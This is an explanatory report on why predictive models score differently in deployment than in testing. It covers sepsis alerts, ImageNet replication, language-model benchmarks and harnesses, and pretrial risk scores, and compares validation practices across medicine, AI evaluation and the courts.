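Most clinical models predict events that staff will then try to prevent. If staff succeed, the model's correct warnings appear as false alarms in the data. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. The model appears less accurate as the drugs prevent more infections.

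Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40% of the flagged patients would have the event, compared with 5% of the other 900. The model's predictions are exactly right, and staff treat everyone it flags.

| Effect of treatment | Events among flagged patients | PPV | Observed / predicted events | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Halves the risk | 20 | 20% | 0.76 | 0.61 |
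| Prevents every event | 0 | 0% | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The model is identical in every row. When treatment works perfectly, its AUROC is worse than chance.

Automatically recalibrating a model on data from patients treated because of its alerts can be dangerous. Suppose treatment halves flagged patients' risk from 40% to 20%. The hospital's data would show a 20% risk for such patients, and the recalibrated model would predict 20%. If staff act only above 30%, the alerts and the treatment would stop, and the risk would return to 40%.

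In the sepsis study, the bias could be in the opposite direction, because alerts may have prompted the orders that define sepsis. A hospital therefore has to work out how alerts could affect its outcome label to judge whether live results are likely to be too low or too high.

One remedy is to withhold the model's output from a random group of patients and measure performance only among them. This gives a fair estimate, but it becomes harder to justify once staff rely on the model, because the patients without it may receive worse care. The estimate is also imprecise unless the group is large. If a hospital with 200 events a year withholds the output from a tenth of its patients, that group will have about 20 events a year, and the ratio of observed to expected events could range from about 0.65 to 1.5 by chance.

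Another remedy is to monitor patients' outcomes, such as deaths from sepsis. These are what the hospital cares about, but they also depend on staffing and treatment, so a rise in deaths wouldn't show that the model was at fault. Statisticians can also try to estimate from the records what would have happened without the alerts. To do this, they need to know who received treatment and why, and they need untreated patients with similar risks for comparison. If staff treat every flagged patient, there are no such untreated patients.

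A practical compromise for most hospitals might be to keep the silent trial as a baseline, log each alert and the response to it, and run another silent trial for each new version. The old version can stay in use during that trial, as long as the hospital accounts for the effect of its alerts on patient outcomes.

### Deciding in advance what will happen

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises hospitals to decide beforehand how large a drop in performance would lead them to change the model, and to base that threshold on clinical importance. When a drop occurs, they should find its cause before choosing a remedy. After any update, they should repeat every test the model had to pass before its first use. Repeating the tests is expensive, but an update that improves average performance can make predictions worse for a smaller group of patients.

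Hospitals also need to decide who may turn a model off. Marcus Schabacker, the president of ECRI, an American healthcare safety nonprofit, put this question to buyers at a conference reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A clinician may need to override one prediction immediately, while someone else decides whether to suspend the model across a unit and whether it is safe to restore it. Schabacker also doubted that requiring a human to check each result offers much protection unless the hospital audits how often the checkers catch serious errors.

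### The position of regulators in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that AI devices will change after approval. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make and how it will make them, and can then avoid a new application for each one. The agency published a draft of its wider guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life in January 2025, but has not finished it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

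Few manufacturers have planned for monitoring on their own. An analysis by Dolin and colleagues, cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, found that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for monitoring after deployment.

ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so the results won't be available soon. If the data cover enough hospitals, they could let buyers compare performance across sites, which a local test can't do, and help small hospitals that can't collect enough cases alone.

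The FDA is still asking for advice on generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a single risk estimate. In August, FDA (2026) invited comments on monitoring and other topics, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses, with conflicting recommendations.

European law requires manufacturers of medical devices to collect evidence about their products in use. The AI Act adds rules for high-risk AI systems, including a chapter on monitoring after sale, but the EU has delayed the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the standards bodies missed their deadlines for the standards that manufacturers can follow to show that they comply. By October 2026 these bodies had published one, on quality management, and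 were still developing the rest.

The EU may also end its fixed five-year cycle for recertifying medical devices. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* describes the European Commission's proposal to do so. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament was due to vote in December on simplifying the device rules. Ending the cycle would remove one scheduled occasion for re-examining a device and leave more to the manufacturer's own monitoring.

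## Whether the same pattern appears outside clinical prediction

Differences in billing codes, laboratory equipment and doctors' habits explain much of what goes wrong when a clinical model is used at a new hospital. These differences don't affect programs that label photographs or answer questions, so the clinical findings might not apply to them. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* calls the question understudied. Researchers and users hope that a model that does well on one dataset will do well on others for the same task, but new methods often fail to do so.

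### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether image classifiers generalize to new data under easy conditions. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, and copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr, the original team's source, with a similar range of upload dates. They paid online workers to pick out the images that showed a named object, using instructions adapted from the originals. They then ran models published over a decade on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

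Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Six of the ImageNet models show the pattern:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
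| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

PNASNet, the most accurate model on the original test images, was less accurate on the new ones than VGG-19 had been on the originals. Recht and colleagues equate the drop in accuracy with about five years of progress, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Chance can't explain the drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Overuse of the old test set seemed a better suspect, since researchers had tuned their models against it for years. But in that case the later models, with more tuning behind them, should have lost the most, and they lost the least. On ImageNet the results lie close to a line:

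new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 60% on the old images would lose 13.6 points on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would lose 11.4. Recht and colleagues admit that overuse of the old images could have raised every model's score by the same amount, which this comparison would not detect.

They suspected instead that the images were the cause. They made three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, and the sets differed only in how often the workers had picked the images as examples of the object.

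| Average share of workers who picked an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets by hand. Changing a selection rule that few readers would notice moved accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best convolutional network and the worst one built after AlexNet.

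The 73% set was meant to match the original test set, whose images the workers picked 71% of the time, yet accuracy on it still fell by 11.7 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a likely reason in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. The share of workers who picked each image was a noisy measure because few workers rated each one. Since the Flickr pool also held many more poor examples than the original test set, a Flickr image picked by seven in ten workers was, on average, less clear than that share suggested. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

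Most of the drop in accuracy probably came from the new test being harder than its makers intended. Similarly, a correct model can score lower at a hospital whose patients are harder to tell apart. The comparison is imperfect because the image models did make more mistakes. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old, even on those most difficult for the models.

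### Why the ranking survived

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how accuracy can fall while the ranking holds. They present it as an illustration, since nobody has shown that it is the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each classifier has a skill s, and it gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives

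accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Two classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 86% and 76% on a test set with mean difficulty μ = 0 and σ² = 1. If μ rises to 0.5, their scores fall to 76% and 64%. The better classifier stays ahead whatever μ and σ are. If we convert the accuracies to the probit scale by applying the inverse of Φ, the old and new scores of all classifiers lie on a straight line.

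So a test can be sound for ranking models but not for predicting how well they will do in use. The ranking holds if the cases that are hard for one model are also hard for the others. Predicting accuracy requires the much stronger assumption that future cases will be as hard as the test cases. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues more generally that even a sound held-out test supports conclusions only about each model's error, and about which model is better, on that one learning problem. Anyone who wants to conclude more has to state and defend the extra assumptions.

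The sepsis results fit this pattern. Version 2 of Epic's model beat version 1 at all four health systems, although its AUROC varied between them. A hospital elsewhere could reasonably have expected version 2 to beat version 1 there too, but not to have the same AUROC.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same straight line in many other settings. They found it for satellite images from later years and for wildlife camera images from new locations. The relationship was much weaker for some artificially corrupted photographs and for Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides in which the new slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models that were nearly equally accurate on slides from the original hospitals could differ widely at the new one. This exception is a concern for medicine because it involves a change of hospital, but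 one collection of slides can't show that model rankings are generally unreliable between hospitals.

### Models that tie on the test

A ranking doesn't help in choosing between two models with the same score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The networks performed almost identically on held-out data but differed more on harder tests, such as photographs with altered contrast. Networks that grade eye photographs for diabetic damage also differed more when the pictures came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

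D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many solutions fit the training data, and the random seed determines which one the developer gets. These solutions score about the same on held-out data from the same source, so a developer who trains and tests only one network can't tell whether it is one of the fragile ones.

This is consistent with the straight lines. The classifiers in the ImageNet study ranged from 21% to 83% in accuracy, and across that range a better score on the old images nearly always meant a better score on the new ones. Among models within half a point of each other, the old score barely predicted which would do better on the new images. NASNet rose from fourth place to a tie for first with PNASNet, and even that order is within the margin of error. Buyers usually choose among the leading models, where the gaps are smallest and the ranking is least reliable.

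Shortcuts can also make a ranking fail, because they break the assumption that the same cases are hard for all models. The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues had higher held-out AUROCs, but lower AUROCs at Indiana, when the hospital was a better clue to the disease. Each network had its own held-out set, so this isn't strictly a reversal of ranks, but someone who picked the network with the highest reported score would have chosen badly.

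### When a person stands between the model and the result

An image classifier's output is its answer, but a language model's answer often goes to someone whose decision about what to do may be quite different from that answer.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten medical cases. Each participant read a case as if the symptoms were their own, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult a language model, and the rest used whatever they would normally use. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models. The figures below are as Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit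 Assumptions*, report them:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the condition | 95% | 34% |
| Chose the right action | 56% | 44% |

People with a language model did no better than people without one.

Raman and colleagues then divided the 61-point fall in diagnostic accuracy into steps. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when the models received a single message from a member of the public instead of a doctor's complete description, and to 64% when they had a whole conversation with that person. The remaining 30 points are the difference in accuracy between the models' conclusions in those conversations and the users' conclusions afterwards.

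The division is rough, as Raman and colleagues say. It comes from one trial, and the split between the first two steps depends on their order. The last 30 points are a remainder, so they may include people who disbelieved a correct answer as well as people who didn't recognise it among several suggestions. A developer would address those two problems differently.

There are other reasons not to treat the 61-point fall as the general effect of human use. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and a current model might ask better questions. The fall was only 12 points for the choice of action, which arguably matters more to a sick person than the name of the disease. The models on their own scored only 56% on that choice, which shows that a high score on one part of a task doesn't guarantee a high score on the next.

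Human use is harder to test with stored data than a change of hospital, because a model's replies affect its later input. When a sepsis model moves to another hospital, the distribution of records changes, but each record exists before the model processes it. A tester can store the records, run any model on them and reweight them to resemble another hospital's. In a conversation, most of the input does not exist until the model has begun to reply. A model that asks about neck stiffness gets different input from one that doesn't, even with the same patient, so stored conversations with one model are a poor test of another.

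The tester also scores the user's decision instead of the model's answer, and a silent trial can't measure that decision. In their plain-language account, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly recognises appendicitis and a patient who dismisses its advice. The result is the same as if the model had been wrong. They conclude that a better benchmark could close only about half of the gap, and that closing the rest requires studies of what people do.

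Clinical researchers distinguish a model's accuracy from its effect on patients, even if they seldom study the effect. People can easily mistake a chatbot's exam score for a measure of both.

Raman and colleagues describe another trial, by Abaluck and colleagues, in which health workers used a language model when deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers rethought their decisions and preferred the notes written with the model's help, but patients who needed the tests were no more likely to get them. *Position* (2026), a paper whose full title states that benchmarks do not measure deployment readiness in clinical AI, notes that some systems with modest benchmark results have brought real clinical benefits while others with strong results failed. If that is common, even the ranking of models may change once people use them. The three models in the British trial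 are too few to test this.

### One model with two scores

A benchmark for language models needs software around the model, called a harness, that presents the task, passes on the model's actions and controls what the model can remember. Changing the harness can alter the result as much as changing the definition of sepsis did, and in one recent case the effect was far larger.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzles with no instructions, in which a model has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

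| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The effort setting changes the score by 24 points on the standard harness but makes almost no difference on the adapted one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% without mentioning the harness beside it. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar gap. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures of 100% on the adapted harness and 70.3% on the standard one.

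ARC Prize verified both figures, so neither is an exaggeration. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is too strong, because the harness doesn't solve any puzzles. Losing its reasoning after every move handicaps a model in a way that many customers would not. For a customer whose own software preserves the reasoning, the adapted figure is the better guide. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. Comparing one company's adapted score with another's standard score would be useless.

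Even a perfect score does not show how the model handles ordinary requests. Mowshowitz, who follows new models closely, found that most user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. According to Mowshowitz, the model solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's reading of other people's reactions, so it is much weaker evidence than a trial.

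Readers can allow for the effect of a harness only if they know which one the tester used. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines what was reported alongside 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, was missing from 93.9%. For benchmarks in which the model acts as an agent, every combination lacked the plan and the limits of the test.

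When developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none. Some of these gaps may come from the databases that Reuel and colleagues used, if developers documented settings that were never added to them. Readers who rely on those databases would still not see the settings.

Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, so scores are rarely checked. Results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 7.2% of those pairs, and in 51.9% of the 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric. Both figures are correct, but they have different denominators, and quoting only the second makes disagreement look seven times as common.

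Rerunning a test rarely produces a difference of that size. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), researchers gave three models the same questions five times, and no model's score varied by more than 1.6 points under the same prompt. Differences in set-up are therefore a likelier cause, at least on benchmarks with many questions. The audit's counts don't show whether developers' scores were usually higher, so they can't be compared with the gaps between Epic's figures and independent ones.

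### Right once and right every time

A regression model gives the same risk whenever it receives the same record, but a language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on another. A stable average score can hide this inconsistency. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, independently on each run. Its score on each run will usually be within two points of 90%, but over five runs it will get about 41% of the questions wrong at least once.

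*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to measure consistency. Its 544 prompts are tasks most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and they come in families of four close variants. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured how often a model could solve a family at least once in several attempts, and how often it succeeded consistently across repeated runs and variants.

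The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and given several attempts, they solved every prompt family at least once. They were consistently right on 80.5% to 92.4% of families, with an average of 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

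Part of the gap is arithmetic, because a stricter measure has to give a lower number. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The choice of prompts also lowers the scores. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Leaving out the prompts that all five always got right makes the test better at showing differences between models, but it also means that 85.8% doesn't estimate how reliable the best models are on everyday easy tasks. Estimating a sepsis model's accuracy from patients chosen because an earlier model had misjudged them would have the same problem.

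A similar pattern appeared at the Tufts hospitals, where Epic's version 2 did much worse when researchers scored every prediction instead of every patient. In both cases, the right figure to use depends on how the output will be used. If a user can easily check an answer, as with a proof that a computer verifies, a model that succeeds once in four attempts may be good enough. For a process that runs unattended thousands of times, the relevant figure is how often the model succeeds consistently. That figure should come from the same kind of task, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and additional reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

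### How far the clinical findings carry over

Models outside medicine also tend to score lower on new data, even when the new data were deliberately made to match the old. The test's rules matter as much as they do in medicine, and developers are no better at reporting them.

Performance seems to fall by more consistent amounts in computer vision than in medicine. Nearly all the ImageNet models lost between 10 and 14 points, whereas the changes in the heart registry ranged from large losses to small gains. This may be due more to the tests than to the models, since all the ImageNet models were tested on the same new images, while each heart model was tested on different patients. When Recht and colleagues changed the images, the average result moved from a 12-point loss to a 2-point gain. Similarly, a single sepsis model's results varied widely between nine hospitals. In both fields, much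 of the variation seems to come from where the models are tested, and testing on a single new dataset can't reveal it.

Nobody seems to have measured that variation for general-purpose models. The same language model may serve a law firm, a school and a tax office, but no equivalent of the nine-hospital study has tested one fixed model on one task and reported results separately for each workplace. Without such a study, a buyer has no estimate of τ and can't calculate a prediction interval for a new workplace, however many benchmark scores the developer publishes. Variation between groups of users is just as uncertain. The British trial used ten cases and members of the public from one country, and results might differ for nurses or for people who use a chatbot every day.

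Most of this evidence also leaves out calibration. ImageNet accuracy and the scores in *Humanity's First Exam* count correct answers, so a confident wrong answer scores the same as a hesitant one. If language models' calibration varies between settings as much as clinical models' does, users in an unfamiliar setting will have trouble telling which answers to check.

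## Which clinical practices other high-stakes AI could adopt

Courts, employers and AI companies also use models whose mistakes are hard to undo, and several groups have proposed that they borrow testing practices from medicine and other regulated fields. Most of these practices suit a score that predicts one event and are harder to apply to a language model that people can ask anything.

### Who proposes borrowing, and what they ask for

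Weidinger, Raji and colleagues make the broadest proposal in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), which draws on the history of drugs, cars and aircraft. They want developers to measure performance in real use. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. They also want developers to keep revising the measures, as happened with car safety. The car industry at first blamed drivers for crashes. It later began to measure how well a car protects the people inside it, and European rules eventually added pedestrians and cyclists. The paper also calls for much more funding for institutions that test AI.

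*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to write down the claim they want to make and then look for the evidence it needs. A model's success on mathematics olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can also solve textbook linear algebra exercises, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, which is a much larger claim about something nobody can measure directly.

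Three papers make more specific proposals. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) wants red teams, which try to provoke a model into harmful output, to register their methods and decision rules in advance. Kaur also wants independent bodies to keep some test prompts secret. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) want outside testers to have more time, more information and deeper access to the most capable models. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) would require any institution that uses AI to make important decisions about people to write a "Validity Case" stating what it claims to know about a person, the evidence for it, the permitted uses, and the changes that would require a new test.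 They accept that nobody has yet shown that their scheme improves decisions.

### A risk score in the courts

American courts already test one kind of model much as these authors recommend. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person before trial and on what conditions. Many courts consult the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine facts from existing records to predict whether the person will miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence. Its developers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial's *Why It Matters*.

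The scale for missing court adds one point for a pending charge, one for a past conviction, and two for a single missed hearing in the past two years. Someone with all three has four points, which puts them in group 4 of 6. The scale for new arrests also has six groups, but the prediction of violence is only a yes-or-no flag.

Multnomah County, Oregon, adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in June 2023. Judges use it to decide how closely to monitor people they release. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*, tested it on 7,077 people whose cases had closed. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, tested it in two judicial districts of New Mexico and summarised an earlier test in a third, Bernalillo County.

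| Place | Cases | AUROC, missed court | AUROC, new arrest | AUROC, violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multnomah County, Oregon | 7,077 | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.524 |
| First District, New Mexico | 2,619 | 0.704 | 0.682 | 0.611 |
| Thirteenth District, New Mexico | 8,253 | 0.700 | 0.666 | 0.574 |
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico | 10,289 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

These values are low by clinical standards but ordinary for criminal justice, where Lovins and Magnuson say most tools fall between 0.60 and 0.70. As with sepsis alerts, the values may also understate the score's accuracy, because people in Multnomah County with higher scores get more monitoring, which may stop some of them from missing court.

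### Independent testing

An outside tester has less reason than the developer to overstate a model's performance or hide a poor result. Outside testing of the PSA is easy to arrange because its weights are public, so anyone with the court and jail records can calculate the scores. Neither study came from Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that developed the PSA. However, Severson and colleagues wrote theirs for the state office that was extending the PSA to new districts, so their study was independent of the developer but not of the office adopting the tool.

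Testers of a frontier language model need the developer's cooperation. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only send prompts and read the replies. At the middle level, they can also see some internal quantities, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words. At the highest, they can inspect the whole model and retrain it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Testers are often short of time too. For example, two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies fear that deeper access would leak their secrets, but Charnock and colleagues think companies could limit this risk with safeguards that auditors in other industries accept, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

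Red-team results depend more on the tester's skill than clinical validation results do. Two competent statisticians who apply the same rules to the same hospital records should get the same AUROC, but when a red team finds nothing, the model may be safe or the team may have attacked poorly. Kaur suggests trying the red team's method on a model known to have the dangerous ability being tested for, much as a laboratory checks a blood test on a sample known to be positive.

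Suppose a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. When it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the multiplier is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and we learn little from the failure. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models that could be used to check these success rates but almost never report the results.

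### Outcomes fixed in advance

Testers who define the outcome after seeing the data can pick the definition that gives the best score. In Multnomah County, a group that included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and victims' advocates agreed on a list of violent offences. The Pretrial Pilot Program's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021), a study of the PSA and three other tools by the body that oversees California's courts, shows how much results can depend on the definition. Depending on the tool, 32% to 38% of released people were arrested again, but only 9% to 12% had a recorded conviction for a new offence by the end of the study. By the study's standards, the PSA's AUROC was excellent for new arrests but only good for convictions.

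Evaluators also need to decide before testing how good a result has to be. An AUROC of 0.62 counts as "acceptable" in the Oregon study, "poor" in the New Mexico one and "fair" in the Californian one, even though the last two cite the same source for their scales. Mukundan and colleagues want evaluators to set the standard in advance wherever they can, and to base it on the harm errors would do.

Language models can be tested this way if they are used for a specific task. Mukundan and colleagues describe a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with access to GPT-4 did better than the control group on practice problems, but worse when they later worked without it. A version designed for tutoring largely avoided this harm. A school that had chosen correct practice answers as its outcome would have concluded that ordinary GPT-4 helped students learn.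 Choosing the outcome in advance prevents cherry-picking, but it still takes someone who knows the subject to choose the right one.

Choosing the outcome to validate a model against is harder in court than in hospital. Doctors can often settle a doubtful diagnosis with another test. But an arrest depends on where the police patrol and what they record as well as on what the person did, and no further test can separate these factors. A risk score can therefore predict arrests well without measuring how dangerous a person is.

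### Several sites, reported separately

As with hospitals, a combined figure can hide a weak site or overstate the model's performance. In the New Mexico study, the AUROC for predicting missed court appearances was 0.704 in one district and 0.700 in the other, but 0.713 for the two combined. This is probably because defendants in the First District had higher scores on average and also missed court more often, so the difference between districts raised the combined AUROC. Only the combined figure reaches 0.71, the study's threshold for a "good" result.

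Separate reporting also shows differences between sites that AUROC doesn't measure. The PSA ranked people about equally well in both districts, but 78.9% of defendants appeared in court in the Thirteenth and only 65.0% in the First. A judge in the First District, which includes Santa Fe, would overestimate how often defendants appear if they relied on the statewide average.

The four results for missed court have a mean of 0.669 and a standard deviation of 0.038. The formula used earlier for nine hospitals gives a 95% prediction interval of 0.53 to 0.80 for a fifth place. The interval is rough because three of the four places are in one state and the New Mexico studies cover only felonies. Even so, this court score seems to vary between places nearly as much as the average heart model, whose standard deviation was 0.055.

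Sites can be compared only if they keep usable records. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases from six districts but could use only 10,872, from two of them. Many jails had lost their release logs or supplied handwritten and badly scanned ones that software couldn't read.

Validating a general-purpose model across sites first requires deciding what counts as a site. If ten government offices use the same version of a language model to sort benefit claims, each office can count the model's errors by the same rules and publish the results. That would give a first estimate of how much such a model's performance varies between workplaces. A public chatbot has no comparable sites, so its developer could report results by language or type of user, but the choice of groups would be partly arbitrary.

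### Reporting guidelines

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Researchers have to say where the data came from, who was eligible, how they defined the outcome and how they handled missing values. They also have to give confidence intervals, explain how performance differed between groups or sites, and say whether others can obtain the code and data. Following the checklist makes omissions easier to see, although it can't fix a badly designed test.

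Both court studies could have used one. Lovins and Magnuson give no confidence intervals for their AUROCs. Their three rules for selecting cases don't mention release from jail, so the sample may include people who stayed in jail throughout and had no chance to miss court. Their overall head counts for the missed-court scale also seem to be copied from the new-arrest scale, since they don't match the counts for men and women. Severson and colleagues call their second district the Eleventh, the Twelfth and the Thirteenth in different places. These slips probably didn't affect the AUROCs, but readers can't be sure.

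Kaur finds bigger gaps in AI safety reports. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early language model, describes a test on 328 prompts. Evaluators judged a response more harmful than a fixed refusal for four of the prompts (1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%). But the company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of these were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so they would care about the missing per-response rate. The sepsis studies had the same ambiguity when they counted patients in one place and predictions in another. In nine such documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

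Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, including the unit of a trial, the number of responses per prompt and the strongest claim the result supports. To suit language models, the template would also need fields for the model version and the test's settings and software. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for clinical trials of AI, already has items for the version and for how people worked with the system.

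The main difference from medicine is enforcement. A medical journal can refuse a paper submitted without its checklist, but an AI company publishes its own safety reports, and no editor can reject them. Voluntary templates may still help. Weidinger and colleagues credit the original model card template with making it more common to report results separately for demographic groups.

### Silent trials

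Multnomah County ran what amounted to a silent trial of the violence flag. Officials elsewhere had found the flag unreliable, so the county calculated it for everyone but left it out of the reports that judges saw. Of the 485 people flagged, 10.1% were later arrested for a violent offence, compared with 5.8% of the other 6,592.

Despite that difference, the flag was wrong about nine times out of ten. Of the 485 people flagged, about 49 were arrested for violence and about 436 were not. Another 382 violent arrests involved people without a flag, so the flag caught about 11% of the cases. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 11.4% and 93.4%, which gives the reported 0.524. The 95% interval is roughly 0.51 to 0.54. Lovins and Magnuson support the county's decision to keep the flag from judges.

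An organisation outside medicine could also test a model on live data if it can store the scores and is willing to wait for outcomes before acting on the scores. A bank could do this with loan applications. A company could do it with a language model that sorts incoming letters, but not with a chatbot, because users have to see the replies.

Many institutions also learn the outcomes only of people they have already favoured. If an employer scores all its applicants but hires without looking at the scores, it will find out how long the people it hired stay, but not how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. Similarly, the Californian study could include only people whom the courts or jails had released. Hospitals have less of this problem, because a patient can develop sepsis whether or not anyone acts on the score.

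### Repeated local checks

California law requires each agency that uses a pretrial risk tool to validate it at least once every three years and publish the study, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. Youssef and colleagues recommend similar repeated local validation to hospitals. Under a version of the California bill published by LegiScan, the agency must use its own most recent data or, if it has none, data from a similar jurisdiction in the state. The council must also keep a list of the agencies that comply and report every year on outcomes and possible bias (LegiScan's *California 2019 SB36 Chaptered* (2019) has the final text).

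Repeating a validation can reveal faults that an overall score doesn't show. Bernalillo County's second validation, in 2024, found about the same AUROCs as its first, but it also found that the PSA's age items had almost no relation to new arrests there, which would be a reason to reconsider them.

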